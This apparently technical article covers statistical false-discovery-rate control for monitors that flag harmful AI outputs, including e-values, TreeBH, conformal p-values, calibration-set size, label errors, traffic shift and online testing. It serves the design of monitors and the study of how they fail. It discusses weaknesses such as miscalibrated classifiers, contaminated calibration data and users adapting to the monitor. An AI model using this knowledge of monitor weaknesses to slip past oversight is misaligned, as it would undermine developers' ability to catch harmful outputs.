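The calculation needs no condition on dependence. It also does not use how the procedure chose the parent categories, so the guarantee for the subcategories would hold even if a team picked the parents by hand. This is a deduction from e-BH and the definition of the selective FDR. Bogomolov and colleagues did not test this procedure, and the deduction does not show how many harms it would find.

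To control the error rate for categories as well, each category needs a valid e-value of its own. The average of its children's e-values will do if its null is the intersection of theirs, but a category could then pass without any subcategory passing. The designer can prevent this by using the largest value of

k × e(k)/n, for k from 1 to n,

where e(k) is the k-th largest e-value among the n children. This never exceeds the average, because k times the k-th largest e-value cannot exceed the sum of the k largest. It is therefore a valid e-value under any dependence. It is also just large enough to ensure that e-BH, with the same q at every level, flags at least one child of every flagged category. It plays the part that the Simes rule plays in TreeBH.

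### What the stronger guarantee costs

With 12 tests and a target of 0.10, e-BH can flag just one hypothesis only if its e-value is at least 12/0.10 = 120. The tree version has the same threshold when it flags only one subcategory in one category. The standard conversion from p-values, 1/(2√p), reaches 120 only when p is about 0.000017 or smaller. Flat BH would flag a single hypothesis at p = 0.0083, and the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure would at p = 0.0027.

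A conversion designed for the number of tests does much better. Goeman and colleagues use a step function that, for 12 tests at 0.10, assigns an e-value of 120 to p-values up to 0.0027, 60 to those up to 0.0054, 40 to those up to 0.0081, and so on. The twelfth step ends at about 0.032, and larger p-values get an e-value of zero. In the example, the e-values are 120 and 15 for two kinds of violence, 20 for one kind of self-harm, and zero for everything else. Violence passes because its average of 45 exceeds the 40 that a lone category needs, and its subcategory with an e-value of 120 also passes.

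| Procedure at a target of 0.10 | Dependence allowed | Subcategories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flat BH, TreeBH | Positive | 3 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | Any | 1 |
| TreeBH for arbitrary dependence | Any | 1 |
| E-BH, flat or on the tree, with 1/(2√p) | Any | 0 |
| E-BH, flat or on the tree, with the step function | Any | 1 |

E-values therefore add no flags here when the monitor has to compute them from p-values. They are more useful when the evidence is an e-value from the start, such as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a score is with and without the harm. An e-process, a running e-value, also remains valid when a team keeps adding data. In either case, large e-values are hard to obtain. To flag 1,000 harms among 100 million tests, e-BH needs e-values of a million, and the chance that an absent harm produces one that large is at most one in a million.

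### Getting more from e-values

Goeman and colleagues prove that every procedure that controls the FDR is a special case of one general method based on e-values, and they use it to improve existing procedures. Their improved version of e-BH, called eBH+, can flag everything e-BH flags and sometimes more, and its guarantee still holds under any dependence.

eBH+ can flag a set of hypotheses only if the set meets a condition for every group of hypotheses that could be the true nulls. For each group, α times the group's average e-value must be at least the share of flags that would be wrong if that group were the true nulls. One of these groups is the actual set of true nulls, so the actual FDP is at most α times that group's average e-value. This average is itself an e-value, with an expected value of at most 1, so the expected FDP is at most α.

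For example, a small tree might have violence above threats and gore, with e-values of 24 for violence, 6 for threats and 0 for gore. At α = 0.10, e-BH on the three nodes flags nothing, because flagging one node requires an e-value of at least 30 and flagging two requires at least 15 for each. This table shows whether eBH+ could flag both violence and threats.

| Nulls that might be true | 0.10 × average e-value | Share of the two flags that would be wrong | Large enough? |
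|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, threats and gore | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Violence and threats | 1.5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Violence and gore | 1.2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Threats and gore | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |
| Violence only | 2.4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Threats only | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Gore only | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The pair fails in one row, so eBH+ flags only violence, which passes on its own in every row. The failing row describes an output that contains violence but no threats or gore, which is impossible if those are the only kinds of violence. Goeman and colleagues show that the general method can ignore impossible combinations, and a monitor could then flag threats as well. But if the taxonomy might be missing a kind of violence, the monitor has to keep the failing row and cannot flag threats. Flagging both violence and threats also controls the full-tree FDR, since the calculation counts them as two separate discoveries.

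When several sets of flags pass, a team can choose among them after seeing the results, and the guarantee still holds for the set it picks. The number of combinations doubles with each extra hypothesis, but Goeman and colleagues give algorithms for eBH+ that avoid checking them all. They also improve the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, though the improved version still flags only one subcategory on the twelve p-values.

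### E-values for several levels at once

Some teams will want to limit the ordinary FDR at each level instead of the selective FDR. *A generalized e-value feature detection method with FDR control at multiple resolutions* (Yu, Ming and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this, developed for choosing variables that predict an outcome. The method can use a different testing procedure at each level, so a monitor could, for instance, test broad categories with one classifier and subcategories with another.

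The method first runs each level's procedure separately. It then gives every flagged item at a level the same generalised e-value, which is the number of items at that level divided by the estimated number of wrong flags, and gives unflagged items zero. These e-values are "generalised" because the expected values for the true nulls need only sum to at most the number of items at the level. Finally, it combines the levels much as the p-filter does, keeping only items that pass at every level.

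In the twelve-subcategory example, BH flags three subcategories at a cut-off of 0.025, so the estimated number of wrong flags is 12 × 0.025 = 0.3. Each flagged subcategory gets an e-value of 12/0.3 = 40. BH on the Simes values flags two categories at a cut-off of 0.05, so the estimated number of wrong flags is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 and each flagged category gets an e-value of 4/0.2 = 20. Keeping three flags among twelve subcategories requires e-values of at least 40, and keeping two among four categories requires at least 20, so all five flags remain.

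This method requires no assumption about how the p-values at one level relate to those at another. But the e-values depend on the conditions of the procedures that produced them, so using BH still requires valid p-values and a dependence condition such as PRDS within each level. The designer could remove the dependence condition by using Benjamini–Yekutieli at both levels and the Bonferroni rule for the category p-values, but the method would then keep only violence and one of its subcategories.

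When a testing procedure involves random choices, Yu and colleagues also average the e-values over repeated runs, which makes the results more stable. In their simulations, one version of the method controlled the FDR at several levels and found at least as many real effects as Katsevich and Sabatti's multilayer knockoff filter. Their main concern was strongly correlated variables within a group, and overlapping harm scores may be strongly correlated too.

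## Do the guarantees hold when the scores come from a trained classifier?

The procedures so far start from valid p-values or e-values, but a harm classifier gives each output only a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability of harm. Conformal inference turns these scores into valid p-values by comparing them with the scores of labelled outputs. This works even with a badly trained classifier, but it needs a lot of labelled data when harm is rare, and the right data for the narrow nodes of a tree is hard to find.

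### Why a harm score is not a p-value

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave six general-purpose language models about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks and recorded the probability each model assigned to "flag". All six were overconfident, meaning they were right less often than those probabilities implied. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of them but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

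If a developer used one minus Llama's harm score as a p-value, it would fall below 0.5 for about 85% of harmless outputs. A valid p-value would fall below 0.5 for at most half of them.

Hu corrected much of the overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a constant fitted on labelled data. Llama's constant was 9.0, which reduces 99% confidence to about 62%. Across the six models, scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It did not change which items each model flagged or how it ranked them.

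Even a well-calibrated score is not a p-value, because the score depends on how common harm is. If a score of 90% is accurate on Hu's benchmark, where half the outputs are harmful, it would correspond to a probability of about 0.9% in traffic where one output in a thousand is harmful. This assumes that the distribution of scores among harmful outputs, and among harmless ones, is the same in both settings.

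### Building a conformal p-value

A conformal p-value uses only the ranking of the scores. The developer needs a calibration set of n outputs that do not contain the harm and that played no part in training the classifier. The calculation has three steps:

1. Score the calibration outputs and the new output with the same classifier.
2. Count the calibration outputs that score at least as high as the new one.
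3. Add one to the count, for the new output itself, and divide by n + 1.

In symbols,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ new score) / (n + 1).

If 11 of 999 calibration outputs score at least as high as the new output, its p-value is 12/1,000, or 0.012.

This works if the new output, when harmless, is exchangeable with the calibration outputs. Outputs are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, as with a shuffled deck of cards. Independent draws from the same traffic are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes exchangeability as the fundamental property that conformal methods require. If it holds and there are no ties, a harmless new output is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so its chance of landing in the top 12 is exactly 0.012. Ties can only make the p-value larger.

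Overconfidence in the classifier does no harm, because it inflates the calibration scores too. Temperature scaling would leave every conformal p-value unchanged. A poor classifier still gives valid p-values, but its scores for harmful outputs will be similar to the calibration scores, so the monitor will find few of those outputs.

Coarse scores are a more serious problem. Hu also asked the models to rate their own confidence from 1 to 10, and for every model these ratings were better calibrated than the token probabilities. But if a harm classifier used a ten-point scale and gave 3% of harmless outputs the top rating, no output could get a p-value much below 0.03, so the scale would be useless for flagging a rare harm.

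### What happens when outputs share a calibration set

A monitor normally compares every new output with the same calibration set, so the p-values are not independent. If the calibration scores happen to be unusually low, all the new p-values will be too small. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the harmless outputs are independent of one another and of the calibration set, this dependence is positive in the sense BH requires (PRDS), so BH still controls the FDR. With a calibration set of size n, the correlation between the p-values of any two harmless outputs is only 1/(n + 2).

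Small correlations can still cause too many false alarms in other methods. Fisher's method, which TreeBH's software offers for computing parents' p-values, adds up evidence from many outputs, so it also adds up their shared error. Bates and colleagues show that with three new outputs for every calibration output, a Fisher test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about 20.5% of the time. By their formula, the rate would be about 43% with a million new outputs and 11,100 calibration outputs. They provide a correction, but the Simes rule is a safer choice for a queue tree.

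The FDR guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, while a developer usually has only one. With 100 calibration outputs, a cut-off of 0.10 can easily produce an actual false alarm rate above 15%. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration outputs, their simplest adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible value from 0.001 to 0.0046. The adjustment matters more when a team reuses a calibration set in successive audits.

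### Unusual outputs and harmful outputs

Bates and colleagues test the null hypothesis that a new output comes from the same population as the calibration outputs. Rejecting it means that the output is unusual, but not necessarily harmful. Suppose the calibration set contains no fiction and a user asks for a crime story. The story might score higher than every calibration output and be flagged. The flag would count as correct under this null hypothesis, but a reviewer would call it a false alarm.

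Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, address the reviewer's problem more directly. Their calibration set is a random sample of labelled cases, both harmful and harmless in a monitor's case, and the null hypothesis is that the new output's label is "harmless". Since nobody has seen that label yet, the truth of the null hypothesis is itself random. With the score function they recommend, the p-value is, apart from ties,

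p = (1 + number of harmless calibration outputs scoring higher) / (n + 1),

where n now counts the harmful calibration outputs too. This approach is known as conformal selection.

Jin and Candès's p-values have a weaker property than ordinary ones. The chance that an output is harmless *and* has a p-value of at most t is no more than t. If a share π of outputs is harmful, the chance that a harmless output has a p-value of at most t can therefore be as high as t/(1 − π). For a harm found in 0.1% of traffic, the difference is negligible. But if 80% of the outputs flagged for harassment contain threats, a threat-free output in that group could have a p-value of 0.05 or less up to 25% of the time. Jin and Candès prove that BH still controls the FDR when the calibration and new outputs are independent draws from the same traffic, or exchangeable in a suitable sense.

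They also show that high confidence in each case separately can still leave many of the selected cases wrong. In a drug-discovery dataset, only 3% of the molecules were active against HIV. Of the molecules that a standard conformal method called active with 90% confidence, about 80% were inactive. At 99% confidence, more than 35% were inactive.

Some harms combine two labels. For example, an output counts as threatening hate only if it is both threatening and hateful. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (2025) extends conformal selection to cases like this, but its FDR guarantee requires the score function to meet an extra monotonicity condition.

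### How many calibration outputs does a monitor need?

The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), for an output that scores higher than the whole calibration set. BH can flag k of m outputs only if that value is at most kα/m, which means

n + 1 ≥ m/(αk).

The monitor needs about 11,100 calibration outputs to flag 900 of a million outputs at an FDR of 0.10. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, express the same limit as a minimum number of flags. With 1,000 calibration outputs, BH flags either at least 9,991 of the million or none.

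Deeper nodes in a tree have stricter thresholds and need more data. This table uses the earlier output trees, with 20 categories and five subcategories in each, and assumes that each of the 900 flagged outputs has one flagged category and one flagged subcategory.

| Node | TreeBH threshold | Calibration outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole output | 0.00009 | About 11,100 |
| Broad category | 0.0000045 | About 222,000 |
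| Subcategory | 0.0000009 | About 1.1 million |

If the upper p-values come from the Simes rule, even the test of the whole output needs the 1.1 million. Each harmful output in this example contains only one narrow harm, so the Simes value can be small enough only if that harm's p-value is at most 0.0000009.

These are bare minimums, because with 11,100 calibration outputs, the highest-scoring one alone determines the cut-off. Under the distribution that Bates and colleagues give for the false alarm rate, about one calibration set in seven would produce more than twice the intended rate. The monitor would then raise over 180 wrong flags instead of 90. With ten times as much calibration data, the chance of more than doubling the rate falls to about one in 200. The adjusted p-values offer another kind of protection, but they need about 51,000 calibration outputs to reach the 0.00009 threshold.

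Randomising the p-values removes their lower limit. The monitor gives each top-scoring output a random p-value between 0 and 1/(n + 1), instead of exactly 1/(n + 1). Deng and Fu prove that BH still controls the FDR if the monitor draws these numbers independently. But the decisions then depend partly on chance. With 1,000 calibration outputs, an output that scores higher than all of them has only a 9% chance of a p-value below 0.00009, and two identical outputs may receive different decisions.

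Deng and Fu show that the guarantee breaks if a developer tries to make the lottery fairer by giving the smallest random numbers to the highest scores. In a simulation with 19 calibration scores, 1,000 tests and a target of 5%, the FDR rose to 31–36%, compared with about 2.5% for independent draws. Randomisation also adds no information about how harmless outputs score. Deng and Fu conclude that it does not generally replace a larger calibration set.

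### Why siblings look like each other

As in the earlier example of threats and gore, an output that contains one harm can get too small a p-value for a related harm that it doesn't contain. If a developer calibrates a threat classifier on wholly harmless text, which is easy to collect, insults that contain no threat will have this problem.

Suppose harassment has two subcategories, threats and insults. A certain threat score is lower than the scores of 0.1% of wholly harmless outputs and 10% of insults that contain no threat. The monitor has flagged 1,000 outputs for harassment, of which 200 contain threats and 800 contain only insults.

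| Calibration outputs | p-value at that score | Wrong threat flags expected among the 800 insults |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly harmless | 0.001 | 0.8 |
| All threat-free traffic, of which 0.1% is insults | 0.0011 | 0.9 |
| Insults without threats | 0.10 | 80 |

The actual number of wrong flags at that score would be 80. Adding a realistic share of insults to the calibration set barely helps, because insults are rare in ordinary traffic but common among outputs flagged for harassment.

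The right calibration set therefore depends on which outputs reach the node.

| Null hypothesis | Suitable calibration outputs |
|---|---|
| Output i is harmless | Outputs free of every listed harm |
| Output i contains no harassment (output tree) | Outputs without harassment that the monitor would flag as harmful, such as those with violence or fraud |
| Output i contains no threat (output tree) | Outputs without threats that the monitor would flag for harassment |
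| Output i contains no threat (queue tree) | All threat-free outputs, in their usual proportions |
| No output in the batch contains a threat | No separate set if the p-value comes from the single outputs |

A queue tree can use ordinary threat-free traffic because its threat family includes every output in the batch. Its average error rate is then correct for typical traffic, although insults will still receive a disproportionate share of the wrong flags. For a rate tree, a developer would instead label a random sample and test the proportion of outputs that contain the harm.

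If the mix of insults and other harassment keeps changing, a developer can calibrate separately against each kind and use the largest of the resulting p-values. The largest p-value is valid for any kind of threat-free output because it is at least as large as the p-value calibrated against that kind. However, this method has less power and needs a calibration set for every sibling, including common combinations of siblings.

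Random sampling finds such data very slowly. At OpenAI's estimated harassment rate, a developer would have to label about 12 million turns to find 1,000 violations, and about 13 billion to find the 1.1 million calibration outputs that TreeBH requires for one narrow harm.

A developer that fixes the harassment threshold in advance can calibrate the threat scores with less extra labelling. Reviewers read the flagged outputs anyway, so last month's harassment flags that contained no threat can serve as the calibration set for threats. If traffic is steady, new threat-free outputs above the same threshold are exchangeable with them. Because the calibration outputs have passed through the same selection, BH can test the flagged outputs at the full 10%, without TreeBH's reduction. If BH flags 200 of 900 outputs as threats, its cut-off is 0.10 × 200/900 = 0.022, which p-values can reach with 44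 calibration outputs.

This follows from the theorem of Bates and colleagues, but it has not been published as a method for monitors. It limits the FDR for threat flags but guarantees nothing about the harassment flags. The argument also requires the fixed harassment threshold, because if BH chooses that threshold from the current batch, whether one output gets through depends on all the others. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops conformal methods whose guarantees hold for selected cases, including cases selected by BH, and notes that the shared calibration data complicates this kind of selection.

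### Which steps from conformal p-values to TreeBH are proved?

Tyagi and Guo (2024), in *Multi-label Classification under Uncertainty*, combine conformal p-values with a tree of labels to narrow down which combination of labels applies to a single output. Each leaf is a complete combination, so three harms give eight leaves and twelve would give 4,096. The null hypothesis at a node is that the output's true combination lies beneath it, and rejecting the null hypothesis rules out that branch. The remaining combinations include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This could tell a reviewer which harms to rule out for one output, but it controls the family-wise error rate for that output, not the FDR across many outputs. Tyagi and Guo also mention the option of calibrating only among nodes with the same parent, which is close to what a threat test needs.

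For TreeBH itself, some of the necessary steps have proofs and others do not.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A p-value for one harm in one output | Proved, with a calibration set that matches the null hypothesis |
| BH across outputs for one harm | Proved for independent outputs |
| A Simes p-value for a whole batch and one harm | Proved under the same conditions |
| TreeBH with one harm score and outputs grouped by customer | Follows from TreeBH's third theorem |
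| A Simes p-value across several harms in one output | Not proved |
| Ordinary TreeBH across several harms | Not proved |
| TreeBH for arbitrary dependence | Proved for any valid p-values |

*Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns with FDR or FWER control* (2025) points out that the Simes result follows from the BH result. In a batch without threats, the FDR is the chance that BH flags anything, and BH flags something exactly when the Simes value is at most α. BH keeps that chance at or below α, so the Simes value is a valid p-value.

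The proofs don't cover trees that contain several harms. Bates and colleagues consider one score per output, but a tree that tests for threats and gore uses two, and conformal inference doesn't control how those scores depend on each other. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (2022) likewise distinguishes the exchangeability of queries from the unknown dependence among candidate labels for one query. Ordinary TreeBH may well work when the scores tend to rise together, but a developer would have to check this on its own data.

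The version of TreeBH for arbitrary dependence avoids the problem but needs much more calibration data. On the tree with 100 million leaves, it divides the subcategory threshold by about 19, which raises the number of calibration outputs required from 1.1 million to about 21 million.

TreeBH's theorems also treat the true labels as fixed. P-values calibrated only on outputs without the harm can satisfy that assumption, but p-values from conformal selection do not. Jin and Candès's proof for conformal selection covers BH applied to a single list, not a tree.

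Independence between outputs is doubtful too, since one conversation can produce dozens of related outputs. Lee and Ren (2026), in *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*, offer a partial solution. "Hierarchical" in their title refers to data that come in groups, such as patients within hospitals, not to a tree of labels. They assume that the groups are exchangeable and that the cases within each group are too. A developer could treat each conversation as a group, although the order of turns often matters. Lee and Ren build e-values from such data and apply e-BH, which controls the FDR. One version of their method relies on random subsampling. The other gives the same answer every time but usually makes slightly fewer discoveries.

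### Wrong labels in the calibration set

Calibration labels are bound to contain mistakes, and the direction of the mistakes matters. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, study what happens when some harmful cases remain in a supposedly clean calibration set. If n₀ calibration outputs are harmless and n₁ are harmful, then for a harmless new output

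P(p ≤ α) ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F).

F is the expected share of the hidden harmful outputs that score at or below the cut-off for α. A reasonable classifier gives most of them high scores, so F is small and the false alarm rate falls below α. Bashari and colleagues found this pattern across nine datasets. The guarantee can fail if the hidden outputs have unusually low scores, for example because they contain a harm the classifier does not detect.

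For a rare harm, though, an error in the safe direction can stop the monitor from catching real threats. Suppose the 11,100 calibration outputs include 11 undetected threats, all with very high scores. A new threat that outscores every harmless calibration output but none of those 11 gets a p-value of 12/11,101, or about 0.001, which is twelve times the 0.00009 needed to flag it.

As a remedy, Bashari and colleagues recommend having people check the highest-scoring calibration outputs, perhaps 50 of them, and removing only those that turn out to be harmful. Their analysis gives approximate control of the false alarm rate, provided the new labels are right. Deleting all the highest-scoring outputs would also remove harmless ones that happened to score high, and they show that this can push the false alarm rate above its limit.

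It is more dangerous for an annotator to make the opposite mistake, labelling a harmless output as a threat and removing it from the calibration set. If that output had the highest score of the harmless ones, the expected false alarm rate at the strictest cut-off roughly doubles. Borderline outputs are the most likely to be mislabelled this way, because they tend to confuse both annotators and classifiers. A developer that lets its own classifier decide which calibration outputs are harmful is in effect removing the highest-scoring ones without checking them.

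### Tuning on the calibration data

Conformal p-values rely on the classifier treating calibration outputs and new outputs alike. If the developer trains the classifier on the calibration outputs, or keeps adjusting its prompt until few of them get high scores, new harmless outputs will tend to score higher than the calibration outputs, so their p-values will be too small.

The remedy is to tune on separate data. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves that a team can combine several scores into one without losing a conformal guarantee if it fits the combination on separate data. If the definition of harm depends on a threshold, such as a minimum severity rating, that threshold also needs separate data. Jin and Candès warn that choosing it from the calibration data can invalidate FDR control. Fitting a temperature to the calibration set is harmless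 because temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores.

### When traffic changes

Exchangeability fails when new harmless outputs differ from the old ones used for calibration, for example when the old ones come from ordinary chat and the new ones from conversations with chemists. If the distribution of harmless outputs stays the same, the p-values remain valid even if harmful outputs become ten times as common.

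Conformal risk control, a related method, sets a confidence threshold for accepting a language model's answers so that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a target. When Kotte calibrated the threshold on one dataset and used it on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. These were hard cases because the model's overall error rate on the new data was already above the target. The tasks also did not involve detecting harm, but the results still show that a conformal guarantee can fail on unfamiliar data.

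If a developer knows how the mix of traffic has changed, it can reweight the calibration outputs to match. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023) develops this approach for selecting cases. Suppose chemistry made up 2% of the calibration set but makes up 10% of current traffic. Each chemistry output then gets a weight of 5, and every other output a weight of about 0.92. If four chemistry outputs and five others out of 9,999 score higher than a new chemistry answer, its p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.003. The method assumes that the weights are right and that only the mix has changed, not which outputs count as harmful. It also cannot help with a topic missing from the calibration set.

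Another approach is to adjust the threshold as new labels arrive. In Kotte's tests, this reduced violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually, but it failed in the same 14 cases of abrupt change at every setting tried. It also needs labels soon after new outputs appear, and if reviewers see only flagged outputs, the monitor won't have those labels for the rest.

The simplest remedy is to calibrate again on recent outputs. To check whether this is needed, a developer can label a fresh sample and compute p-values for the harmless outputs in it. Out of 2,000 harmless outputs, about 20 should have p-values of 0.01 or less, and 60 would be a clear sign that recalibration is needed. But a sample that small provides almost no evidence about a cut-off of 0.00009, which only about one harmless output in 11,100 should meet. Users who learn what the monitor flags will also change how they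 write, so data collected before they adapted may represent later outputs poorly.

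## Do the guarantees hold when the same outputs are audited again and again?

Repeated auditing covers four situations. A monitor may check new outputs in successive batches. A safety team may gather more evidence on a question it has already tested. A developer may rescore old outputs with the same classifier or a newer one. Someone may change the target FDR or the list of harms after seeing the results. Each can break the guarantees for a different reason, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

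### Why monthly control does not add up to yearly control

Suppose a team runs BH at an FDR of 0.10 on each month's outputs, and for a whole year none of them contains a harm on its list. Each month then has up to a 10% chance of producing flags, all of them wrong. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one false flag during the year is

1 − 0.9¹² = 72%.

In those years, every finding in a summary would be a mistake. The FDR for the year is therefore 72%, even though the team held it to 10% every month. In *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, Javanmard and Montanari (2015) describe the same problem in science, where researchers who test hypotheses without regard to earlier discoveries keep producing false ones.

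The problem is much smaller for a harm that turns up every month. If each monthly batch produces 900 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, the year's total is 10,800 correct and 1,200 wrong, so 10% of the flags are still wrong.

The simplest remedy is to divide the FDR target by the number of audits. Running twelve monthly audits at 0.10/12, or about 0.0083, keeps the yearly FDR at or below 0.10 however the months depend on one another, because the yearly FDP cannot exceed the sum of the monthly FDPs. But the team has to know in advance how many audits it will run, and a month with many harmful outputs gets the same strict level as a month with none.

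Another option is to run BH every month on all the outputs collected so far. This controls the FDR on any date fixed in advance, but it can withdraw earlier flags. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a target of 0.10. The first p-value is 0.1, so BH flags that output. The second is 0.2, and when BH is run again on both, it flags neither. A team can withdraw a flag that is still waiting in a review queue, but it can't easily withdraw one after banning the user.

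### Online FDR control

Online procedures decide on each hypothesis as it arrives, without knowing how many will follow. Foster and Stine introduced the first of them, alpha-investing, in 2008. It starts with a set amount of permitted error, uses some of it on every test and adds more after each discovery. Javanmard and Montanari later introduced two other rules, LOND and LORD. LOND sets its thresholds based on the number of discoveries so far, while LORD sets them based on how recent the discoveries are.

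Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, write out an improved version called LORD++. The threshold for test t is

α(t) = s × γ(t) + (α − s) × γ(t − τ₁) + α × [γ(t − τ₂) + γ(t − τ₃) + …],

where α is the target FDR, s is the starting budget and τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the times of the earlier flags. The numbers γ(1), γ(2), … never increase and add up to 1.

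Suppose a team tests every month the null hypothesis "no output in this month's batch contains a threat", using α = 0.10, s = 0.05 and γ(k) = 1/2ᵏ.

| Month | Threshold | p-value | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.025 | 0.30 | No |
| 2 | 0.05 × 1/4 = 0.0125 | 0.004 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.05 × 1/8 + 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.031 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.05 × 1/16 + 0.05 × 1/4 + 0.10 × 1/2 = 0.066 | 0.20 | No |
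| 5 | 0.05 × 1/32 + 0.05 × 1/8 + 0.10 × 1/4 = 0.033 | 0.04 | No |

The five thresholds add up to 0.167, roughly the number of wrong flags to expect if every null were true. Dividing this by the two flags gives 0.084, which is below the target. LORD++ keeps this ratio at or below α at every step, much as BH does for a single batch. In a year without threats, the thresholds would add up to less than 0.05, so the chance of a false flag would be under 5% instead of 72%.

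LORD++ controls the FDR if the p-value of every true null is independent of all the others. It controls the modified FDR (mFDR), the expected number of wrong flags divided by the expected number of flags, under the weaker condition that each such p-value is valid given the earlier decisions. The mFDR is a looser standard because periods with many correct flags can make up for periods in which every flag is wrong.

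Testing single outputs this way is hard when harm is rare. The γ's never increase and add up to 1, so γ(t) is at most 1/t. After a million outputs without a flag, the threshold is at most 0.05/1,000,000, which is at least as strict as a Bonferroni correction at 5%. The threshold can be higher once flags arrive steadily. If the monitor flags one output in a thousand, the average threshold can be as high as 0.10/1,000 = 0.0001, the same cut-off that BH reached on a batch of a million.

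SAFFRON, a refinement of LORD++, subtracts nothing from its budget for a test whose p-value is at or below a chosen λ, and subtracts the threshold divided by 1 − λ for every other test. With λ = 0.5, about half of the true nulls use none of the budget and the rest use twice their thresholds, so the savings come from false nulls, which usually have small p-values. A monitor that checks mostly harmless outputs would therefore save very little.

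All of these rules assume something about dependence. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, remove the assumption with e-LOND, which uses e-values, the measures of evidence behind e-BH. The procedure fixes a sequence of numbers β(t) that add up to α. If it has raised R flags before test t, it flags the new hypothesis when

e(t) ≥ 1/[β(t) × (R + 1)].

The proof resembles the one for e-BH. A wrong flag at test t raises the FDP by one divided by the final number of flags. That number is at least R + 1, so the increase is at most β(t) × e(t), which has an expected value of at most β(t). These bounds sum to at most α over all tests. Rare harms are again hard to flag. With a non-increasing sequence and no earlier flags, the millionth output would need an e-value of ten million.

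LORD and e-LOND never go back to flag an output they did not flag at first. Liu and colleagues use online BH, which can flag old outputs later but never removes a flag. When it raises k flags in total, the threshold for output j is kαγ(j). Suppose α = 0.10, γ(1) = 1/2 and γ(2) = 1/4, and the first two p-values are 0.06 and 0.04. The first output is not flagged when it arrives, because its p-value is above the threshold of 0.05. When the second arrives, the thresholds for two flags are 0.10 and 0.05, so the procedure flags both. Liu and colleagues prove that this controls the FDR at every step for conformal p-values from one fixed calibration set, provided the calibration and new outputs are independent draws from the same traffic, so the proof does not cover traffic that changes over time. On a set of job candidates, online BH found about 80% of the qualified ones by step 200, compared with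 about 10% for a Bonferroni version.

### What reviewers' verdicts can add

Reviewers eventually find out whether a flag was right, but the standard online rules ignore this information. Lu and colleagues use it to recover part of the budget. When an output is harmful, the null hypothesis is false and flagging the output cannot be an error. Once a reviewer confirms the harm, the procedure therefore redistributes the threshold used for that test across later tests.

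If reviewers in the five-month example confirm each flag before the next test, the threshold rises from 0.031 to 0.0375 for month 3, from 0.066 to 0.0875 for month 4, and from 0.033 to 0.044 for month 5, so the last p-value, 0.04, now passes. The procedure works even if reviewers see only the flagged cases or deliver their verdicts late, and it has the same two guarantees as LORD++.

The gain nearly disappears when a monitor tests individual outputs for a rare harm. If it tests a million outputs at an average threshold of 0.0001, the thresholds add up to 100. Confirming 900 harmful outputs would recover only 0.09 of that 100.

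Verdicts can also improve the calibration set. Lu and colleagues add each output to the set after the decision, if its true label is harmless. When the harmless outputs are exchangeable, this makes their conformal p-values independent of one another, which they are not with a fixed calibration set. However, this result requires a correct label for every output immediately after the decision, and a team whose reviewers read only flagged outputs doesn't have those labels. If the team added only the false alarms, the calibration set would fill up with high-scoring harmless outputs and the monitor would miss more harm. If it instead assumed that all unflagged outputs were harmless and left out the false alarms, the p-values would be too small.

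Even with full labels, Lu and colleagues prove control of the mFDR only for a cautious version of their rule that gives the usual reward only for flags that turn out to be wrong. The version that rewards every flag controlled the FDR in their simulations, but there is no proof that it does so for these p-values.

### One calibration set, many audits

Few teams can label a new calibration set for every audit, and a team that reuses one carries its errors into each audit. In the earlier example with 11,100 calibration outputs, about one set in seven would lead to over 180 wrong flags per audit instead of 90. A team that used such a set for monthly audits would get more than 2,160 wrong flags in a year instead of 1,080, because the errors would not average out across months.

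With a new set of 11,100 outputs each month, lucky and unlucky sets would partly cancel out, and the chance of doubling the yearly total would fall to about one in 400. The team could get the same protection by labelling all 133,000 outputs at the start and using them as one large set, but that set would not reflect later changes in traffic.

Sharing a calibration set also changes the 72% calculation, which assumed independent audits. The chance of at least one false flag in a clean year will usually be lower than 72%. But in years when the team has an unlucky calibration set, false flags will cluster, and several audits may produce them.

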